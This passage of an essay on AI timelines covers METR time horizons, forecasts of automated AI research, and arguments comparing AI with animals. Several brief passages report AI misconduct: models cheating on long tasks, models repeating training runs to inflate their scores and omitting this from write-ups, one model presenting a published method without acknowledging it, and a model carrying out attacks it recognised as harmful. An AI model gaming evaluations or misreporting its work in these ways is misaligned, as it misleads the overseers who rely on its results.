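In January 2026, Cotra extended the slow long-run trend, raised the result a little in case progress had sped up, and predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Opus 4.6 had already reached about half of that and that her forecast looked much too low.

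### How much reliability is enough?

Few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of all assignments, but requiring 80% success makes the time horizon much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of about 5.5. That is about 2.5 doublings, or ten months if the horizon doubles every four months. The forecast date for one-month tasks therefore moves from May 2027 to March 2028, and for one-year tasks from July 2028 to May 2029. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* infers from METR's results that the 50% horizon stays a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizon, so the gap doesn't close as models improve.

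The curve that fits GPT-5's two horizons gives a horizon of about half a minute for 99% success. That is about 280 times shorter than its 50% horizon and would delay the one-year task by 33 months, to the spring of 2031. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The half-minute figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that changing the required reliability alone can move a forecast date by years.

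### How solid is the trend?

The starting point is uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At four months per doubling, starting from 66 hours would make every forecast date ten months earlier, and starting from 5.3 hours would make it five months later. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in early 2026. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. Continuing the four-month trend to December 2026 gives a horizon of about 68 hours, far beyond what METR can reliably measure with those tasks.

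Cheating also inflates the scores. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had not legitimately solved them.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because those tasks would then appear shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

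A tenfold increase in the human time a task takes adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from 228 tasks and 26 models how difficulty for AI rises with human time. It barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore took little improvement in ability. But the leading models passed half an hour by the end of 2024, and growth did not slow down afterwards. The rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours took 14 months, a doubling about every 3.4 months.

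### A ladder from coding to superintelligence

A one-year horizon still does not specify what AI will replace. The AI Futures Project tries to connect the two with a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The third is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which is far beyond any human.

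The Automated Coder can be narrow, since it needn't know any law or be able to comfort a patient. The Superhuman AI Researcher needs better judgement about what to try, but only in one field. TED-AI is the first milestone that requires broad ability, and it is more demanding than strong AI because it must match top experts rather than ordinary people. AI could therefore be able to do an ordinary office worker's job before TED-AI arrives.

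The project's authors revised their dates for the Automated Coder twice between April and August 2026.

| Forecaster | Median before April | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

In April the AI Futures Project relied mainly on time horizons. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's new tasks and models showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It reflects his judgement about what the milestone requires,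 which horizon measurements can't determine.

By August the authors wanted a better yardstick. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it a huge weakness of time horizons that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

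5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This gives May 2028. But the present uplift is hard to measure. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and a starting uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029.

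The authors also tried company revenue as a measure and found that all three methods gave similar dates. They call this "somewhat encouraging", which seems fair, though the same people chose the settings for each method. They were still very unsure. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of not having one until after October 2070. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

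### Why one narrow ability could set the date

Coding and AI research get so much attention because AI that is good at them could help build better AI. AISI's *Technical primer*, from the British institute that tested Mythos 5, describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and that research produces more capable AI. If the loop needs no human help, people often call it recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months.

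Suppose strong AI is ten years away at today's pace, but AI takes over AI research after two years and makes it ten times as fast. The remaining eight years of progress then take about ten months, and strong AI arrives in 2.8 years. If AI takes over research a year later, strong AI arrives in 3.7 years. Nearly all the uncertainty is about when AI can do research, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about how hard medicine or law is for AI without changing the date much.

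The factor of ten is the weak point. If a fifth of research time goes on waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, and everything else becomes ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10), or about 3.6, and strong AI arrives in 4.2 years. While that bottleneck remains, research can't go more than five times as fast, however clever the AI is. New ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. AISI therefore warns that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

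Writing code is also different from deciding what code to write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Coding benchmarks are a reasonable guide to engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, but a much weaker guide to whether an AI can choose a promising line of research and drop a poor one.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

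METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 estimating how fast the company was improving its models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, the rate of improvement was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

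The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

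Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors.

The AI Futures Project treated the assessment as a major surprise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That is about 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

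The authors all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
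| Straight-line growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they look. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and several depend on the same METR estimate or on employees' opinions of how much AI helps them. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80%, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3. The authors' own model gave one result less than a 4% chance. They mostly took this as a reason to doubt the model, but it is also a reason to doubt the result.

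In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The News International uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than a loop in which AI develops its successors without people. The remark is also a company's account of its own progress, so it adds little to METR's outside assessment of Anthropic.

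Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do a whole research project by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, without internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

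Fable 5's technique did not help. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of time, because it made training much slower. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let luck improve their scores. Both acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the results, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention it in its write-up. A research assistant saves scientists much less time if they have to check every result.

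The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still could not fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test was harder than it looks, because Epoch chose a human project that had already succeeded. Many capable researchers with the same chips and one attempt would also have failed to invent something as good. The test also covers only one technique. Even so, a company could not safely replace its human researchers with AI that performs like this.

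METR and Epoch were measuring different things. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers much faster but still be unable to replace them. METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 supports this distinction. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 therefore requires AI to go from helping researchers to replacing them in about a year. Rapid progress makes that possible, but the acceleration measured so far isn't enough to show that it will happen.

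### What coding trends leave out

METR's original tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. Most jobs are messier. A manager may not know what she wants until she sees a first draft, and two clients may want incompatible things. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it performs substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

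Internal company figures suggest that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the horizons at 80% success that OpenAI and Google report for real work with the estimated horizons that METR's trend implies for the same models. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months, which would move the forecast for one-year tasks at 80% success from May 2029 to early 2031. The delay would be longer if horizons on real work keep growing more slowly than the trend, as Naam finds they did at OpenAI between June and October. However, the comparison converts general capability scores into METR horizons, and some of the gap may come from that conversion.

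Independent tests on real work at least point in the same direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, met the group's standard for an employee.

Judgement has been especially hard to measure. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgement was improving too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above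 the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Everyday organising may be harder for AI than advanced mathematics. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and a 20% chance that it could organise a 100-guest wedding. By August, AI had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Planned Obsolescence rates it as unclear whether AI can organise the party, and the wedding as far from achieved. Cotra thinks weak reliability and judgement would cause serious trouble in a project the size of the wedding. A wedding planner has to deal with caterers who don't reply and relatives who change their minds, and can't repeat the day if something goes wrong.

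Time horizons are also weak evidence of how well AI learns on the job. METR gives the AI and its human testers the same instructions, and the testers know little about the project beforehand, so METR is comparing the AI with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has spent three years with the same software and colleagues may do in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. An AI that can't build up that kind of knowledge could match every new hire and still be unable to replace experienced staff.

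Trend and compute models leave out physical skill entirely. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Strong AI need not have a body, but fully automating labour would require robots. Faster AI research might help design them, but companies would still have to build factories, test the machines and install them one workplace at a time.

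## What do comparisons with lizards, cats and squirrels say about timelines?

Trend models leave out physical skill, but some well-known sceptics argue from it that human-level AI must be far off, because no machine can do everything a lizard, a cat or a squirrel does. That follows only if machines have to gain abilities in roughly the order evolution produced them, and so far they haven't followed that order. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, although nobody had yet built a robot that could run a household.

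### The argument from evolution

Animals found food, escaped predators and made their way home for hundreds of millions of years before humans used language or arithmetic. People still rely on those older abilities. For example, someone planning a trip across town uses a memory for places that many other mammals share. If machines have to develop abilities in the same order, we can measure their progress by the most advanced animal they can match, and a machine that can't match a lizard still has most of its development ahead.

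To get a date from these comparisons, a forecaster also has to decide how fast machines will move from one animal's level to the next. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did so in *The Universal Robot* (1991). He compared the best robots of the day with the simpler invertebrates and expected four further stages. In one of his examples, a kitchen robot bangs its elbow while chopping beef. At the reptile stage, it keeps doing so until someone moves it or changes its program. At the small-mammal stage, it gradually learns to use its other arm. At the monkey stage, it practises in a simulated kitchen beforehand, and at the human stage it can also reason about what the simulation contains. Moravec's *Robots* (2000) gave later dates for the same stages.

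| Stage | What the robot can do | Date given in 1991 | Date given in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | Follow fixed programs for simple chores | 2000–2010 | 2020 |
| Small mammal | Learn from success and failure | 2010–2020 | About 2030 |
| Monkey | Rehearse a task in simulation | 2020–2030 | No exact date |
| Human | Reason about the world | 2030–2040 | By mid-century |

Moravec based these dates on computing power. He estimated that the largest animal nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years, while robot controllers' processing power doubled every year or two. Reptiles appeared a little over 300 million years ago, which allows for about 21 doublings. At those rates, machines would need between 21 and 42 years to go from reptile level to human level. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec put the two stages thirty years apart, with a lizard-like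 robot by 2010 and a human-like one by 2040.

The early stages took longer than Moravec expected. In 1991 he thought that a billion calculations a second would give a robot roughly the brain power of a reptile. By 2000 robots had that much computing power, but he compared them with guppies and thought that matching a lizard would take tens of billions of calculations a second. This supports the sceptics' view that faster computers don't automatically produce animal-like skill.

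### Brooks's lizard and Sotala's reply

Rodney Brooks hoped for a lizard-level machine within thirty years, by 2044, "if we are spectacularly lucky". If human-level machines come thirty years after lizard-level ones, as on Moravec's ladder, they would arrive in about 2074. But Brooks expected it to take centuries to build a machine with a will of its own that could be malevolent. He and Moravec compared machines with the same animal, so most of the difference between their forecasts comes from how fast they thought machines would improve.

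Brooks had reasons for expecting slow progress. In the Robohub essay, he points out that even sheep treat people as a special kind of thing, which a Roomba doesn't. He also wanted to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain produce all the worm's behaviour before he would believe that anyone could simulate the human cortex within fifty years. That is a fair test for people who want to copy brains, but it matters much less for language models, which engineers built without copying any animal's brain.

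He gave no test for a lizard's "intentionality", so it is hard to say whether his forecast has already come true. A coding agent can carry out a far longer plan than any lizard, but it hasn't done the physical things a lizard does, such as catching flies.

Brooks also appealed to the poor record of AI forecasting. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had studied 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and a large share put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing and told his readers to relax. Sotala replied, in a comment preserved by MIRI, that this was a curious step. If nobody knows when human-level AI will come, he wrote, "we shouldn't be too confident in our predictions in either direction".

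MIRI also compares AI with flight. Someone in 1850 who knew about all the failed flying machines could reasonably have doubted that one would work within sixty years. But they had no good reason to be confident that flight was centuries away, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. MIRI concedes that people thinking about AI might instead be in the position of someone in 1750. To know that AGI will arrive nearer to 2500 than to 2100, a forecaster would need to understand quite well how to build it.

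Sotala was right that a record of bad guesses can't support a confident late date. But two people who both have no idea when AGI will arrive can still assign very different probabilities. If one spreads belief evenly over the next thousand years, AGI has a 3% chance of arriving within thirty. If the other thinks it equally likely to take 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, and spreads each share evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance is about 49%. Brooks's list of abilities that machines lacked was a better argument because other people could check it, although language models have since acquired some of those abilities.

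### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, prefers to compare AI with a house cat. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his arithmetic from February 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion adjustable numbers each, or 1.76 trillion. The two were about the same size, but the cat understood the physical world and could plan complex actions much better, so LeCun concluded that AI researchers were missing "something conceptually big".

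Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, objects that a connection between brain cells is much more complicated than a single number in a model. If each connection were equivalent to a hundred such numbers, the cat's brain would be about 90 times as large as GPT-4, and size alone might explain the difference. Some of his readers made the opposite point, that a cat uses much of its brain for seeing, hearing and moving, which a chatbot doesn't have to do. LeCun's arithmetic can't show that a concept is missing unless someone first works out how to compare brain connections with the numbers in a model.

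By October 2024, LeCun was using the comparison with cats to argue against urgency. He wrote, in a post that EconLog reproduces, that researchers needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people.

He has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, but still makes the comparison. In July 2026, he cited as proof the lack of domestic robots and of "Level 5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). He thinks text leaves out most of what matters about the physical world. All the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes.

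For a child who is awake twelve hours a day, that works out at about 1.6 megabytes a second. Much of it, as LeCun accepts, repeats what the child saw a moment before, so an equal number of bytes doesn't mean an equal amount to learn from. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn how objects behave, so touching things and acting on them may matter more than the quantity of video.

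AMI Labs is building "world models", which predict the state of the world after a given action. A machine could then plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions. LeCun's models predict a simplified description of a scene rather than every pixel of a video, because too much of the detail is unpredictable, such as where each drop will land when a bottle spills. In April 2026 he said that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). This puts his earliest date after April 2031, several years later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

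In the same lecture, LeCun said that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British tests in which Claude Mythos 5 could often recognise that an attack would do harm and went ahead anyway.

### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if people understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). He called language "a small veneer on the surface". A squirrel learns by trying things and seeing what happens, without being shown examples of the correct action, whereas a language model learns mostly from examples of what people wrote. Sutton said that such a model has no real goal and does not change when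 events differ from its predictions.

Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon. He gave the example of Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps, including preparing the meat without poisoning anyone, that no single person could work them all out. People learn it by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

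His position leaves some room for language models. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that they represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also called their tendency to lose old knowledge when they learn new things "totally curable".

Sutton's squirrel comparison is therefore a poor argument for a late date. If reaching squirrel-level AI is almost all of the work of reaching human-level AI, the rest should follow soon after, and squirrel-level AI could itself come quickly if the main obstacle is one fixable fault. According to the podcast summary *EP20* (2025), LeCun similarly thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching dog-level intelligence, not human-level. On either view, someone who waited for a convincing robot squirrel or dog before preparing for human-level AI would have very little time left.

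### The small step from chimpanzee to human

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the same ladder to argue that machines may pass through the human range very quickly. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, though people tend to picture them at opposite ends. A machine might look unimpressive for years as it slowly climbs to the level of a chimpanzee, then pass both people within a short time. Nick Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence*.

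The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six or seven million years ago, a little over 1% of the 550 million years since animals with complex nervous systems became common. In that time, the human brain grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. A tripling is 1.6 doublings, so at Moravec's rate for robot controllers, a machine would take 1.6 to 3.2 years to make the same gain. This is only an illustration, because a brain three times as large isn't three times as clever.

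The argument is about how long machines will take to cross the human range, not when they will enter it. MIRI separates these questions in its reply to Brooks and Searle. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after the first AGI, but he thought the experts surveyed in 2013 were too sure that AGI would come this century. The median expert gave only a 10% chance that human-level machines would still not exist in about 2070. Bostrom thought there was a more than 10% chance that they would still not exist even in 2100.

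One objection is that people may owe most of their advantage over chimpanzees to language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. If so, the step from chimpanzees to people was unusually large, and there may be no similar step for machines beyond human level. But AI systems can already use language, and their knowledge is easier to pass on. A company can copy a trained model exactly, while a professor needs years to teach a student part of what she knows.

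Progress in mathematics has been about as fast as Yudkowsky's picture suggests. The Riemann proof came just over three years after Google DeepMind's researchers rated the leading chatbots as little better at it than an unskilled person. Hong's tests at Epoch suggest that progress in ordinary work has been much slower. Machines are crossing the human range much faster in some subjects than in others, so nobody can give a single date for when they will pass it.

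### Giving machines the animals' tests

A more direct way to compare machines with animals is to give them similar tests. The Animal-AI environment does this with tasks that copy laboratory experiments with animals. A program moves an agent around a simulated three-dimensional arena to find food. In some tasks, the food disappears behind a wall and the agent has to remember that it is still there. Researchers used the environment for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, whose ten levels test different skills.

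*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put language models in control of the agent and compared them with 59 children and the ten best entries from the competition. The children did convincingly better than the models. Their ranges overlapped on only four levels, where the models did very badly. The models never beat the best competition entries either. They matched them on four levels, but success rates there were so low that the test may have been too hard to show a difference.

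The competition entries had an advantage because their designers had trained them for this environment. The children had no such training, so the language models' poor results against them are more telling. The experiment shows that the language models of 2024 had less physical common sense than children, but no cats or lizards took part, so we can't infer which animal the models could match.

*CheeseBench* (2026) comes closer to an animal comparison. Each of its environments follows a published rodent experiment, and it takes approximate rodent scores from the scientific literature. Like a rat in a maze, the language model receives no instructions. It gets only a number showing how much reward it has earned. But the rat can also use its whiskers, sense of smell and legs, so a rat and a model with equal scores may have solved quite different problems.

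The ARC-AGI-3 games, which also have no instructions, provide more recent evidence. GPT-6 Astra learned them in fewer actions than people, which it could only do by changing its behaviour in response to what happened. Sutton's description therefore no longer fits the best models, at least while they are working on a task. But unlike a squirrel, a model keeps what it learned after the task only if people save its notes or train it again. The games are also turn-based, so they don't test whether a model can act in real time, as a squirrel must.

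### Is there only one ladder?

Moravec himself gave a strong reason to doubt that machines must develop in the order that animals did. He recalled in his 1991 essay that in the early 1970s, programs that only reasoned performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. By 1991, two computers at Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but engineers could build only a complicated, unreliable machine to move ordinary chess pieces.

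This pattern, in which tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals that saw or moved badly died, and over hundreds of millions of years this selection made brains extremely efficient at seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it. He estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

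Moravec expected that engineers might develop some of the most advanced abilities, such as reasoning, before simpler ones. His four stages describe robots, so they don't imply that machine reasoning has to wait for a robot as capable as a lizard. He thought that separate reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" forty years later, in about 2031, and that robots would use them once they had a good enough model of their surroundings.

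His explanation doesn't mean that abilities with a long evolutionary history will always be difficult for machines. Vision is one of the oldest of these abilities, and engineers got machines to do parts of it once they had a suitable method and enough data. LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional neural network, made machine vision good enough for phone cameras and medical scans.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, doubts that language models belong on the same scale as animals. In an October 2025 essay quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, he wrote that AI researchers are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals, meaning imperfect copies distilled from humanity's documents. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy traces the difference to what shapes each kind of mind. An animal has to cope with many dangers, and failing at any one of them can kill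 it, so evolution favours broad competence. Companies train a language model to imitate text, then to earn rewards on particular problems and to please users. A model can stay in use even if it can't count the letters in "strawberry", so its abilities can be much more uneven than an animal's.

A model could skip the lower rungs because it starts from the writings of people, who had already climbed them and recorded much of what they learned. LeCun would answer that those writings omit most of what a cat knows. Both points can be right, because a model trained on text should be good at law and bad at physical skills such as jumping. Karpathy doesn't think this difference between models and animals has to be permanent. In an interview that Willison quotes, he said researchers could and should make models more animal-like over time.

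Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count. People can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, but it would be unfair to call them stupid for that.

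Suppose a cat scores 90 out of 100 for getting around a house and 0 for mathematics, while a language model scores 20 and 100. If both skills count equally, the model has the higher average, 60 to 45. If getting around counts for 70% of the total, the cat is ahead, 63 to 44. The cat takes the lead once that skill counts for more than about 59%. LeCun and his critics could agree on every score and still disagree about which is smarter if they weighted the skills differently.

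Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". They expect even very capable AI to fail sometimes at tasks that people find obvious. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but optical illusions reveal blind spots in people too, and we don't take those as proof that people lack general intelligence. Failing to match a cat therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is far from human level at other things. Their argument also counts against Yudkowsky's scale, because "slightly above chimpanzee" has no clear meaning for a system that proves theorems but can't peel a banana.

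Even so, some abilities depend on others. An agent that can't remember yesterday will have trouble running a month-long project, however good it is at mathematics. Forecasters still need to ask which abilities their target depends on and whether machines have them, even if they don't rank intelligence on a single scale.

### What the Riemann proof shows

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which are closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, all of these points lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that AI had already proved that the other points are at most 3/8 away from this line.

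On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof, which he had found by working with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed the steps.

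Claude is a language model, the kind of system that LeCun calls helpless in the physical world. He may be right, but Claude still contributed to this proof, one of the hardest pieces of reasoning that anyone has attempted. This suggests that advanced reasoning doesn't have to wait until machines have the physical competence of a lizard or a cat.

The strongest reply is that Claude didn't do it alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the AI over several months, and doubts that current AI could have managed without him. This is a good reason not to treat the proof as evidence of AGI. It is a much weaker defence of the argument from evolution, because Alpöge contributed mathematical judgement rather than physical skills such as walking or picking things up.

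Claude learned mathematics from people, whose own intelligence did pass through the animal stages, as a defender of the ladder could point out. This doesn't make timelines longer, because the textbooks already exist and a company can train a model on them without repeating human evolution.

Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics. He told Patel in 2025 that solving mathematical problems is more like computation or standard planning, and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas it has to learn from experience how the physical world responds. The proof is consistent with his view, though it shows how much a machine can do without that experience.

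Forecasters had also put these achievements in the wrong order. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had placed the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, later than "every task". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 one week before Alpöge's announcement. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A proof checker can test a mathematical step without damaging anything, but a robot may break many plates while learning to wash up.

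### What animals can still do better

The sceptics have a strong case when it comes to physical skills. According to a November 2026 Robohub article, the latest report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a body) among the most inspiring open grand challenges. A robot can't get the missing skill from mathematics, because it has to cope with wet cups, loose rugs and children who run across its path.

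Everyday common sense has also improved more slowly than formal reasoning. *CogGym* (2026) collected 258 experiments on human common-sense reasoning from 100 papers and gave them to 50 language models. It measured how well the models' answers predicted people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best models scored 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Using half of the human participants to predict the other half gave scores of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Newer and larger models did better, but gains were considerably slower than in mathematics and coding.

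The especially low score for video fits LeCun's claim that language models have a poor grasp of how the physical world behaves. But the test measures how closely a model agrees with people, who are sometimes wrong, so a model could score lower by reasoning better than they do.

Learning throughout life may matter more for strong AI than any of this. As Patel told Sutton, every mammal can learn this way and current AI systems can't, although almost no animal can do the mathematics that AI can handle. GPT-5's score of 0 for storing new memories reflected the same gap. External notes help, but an agent that relies on them has to reread them all each time it starts work.

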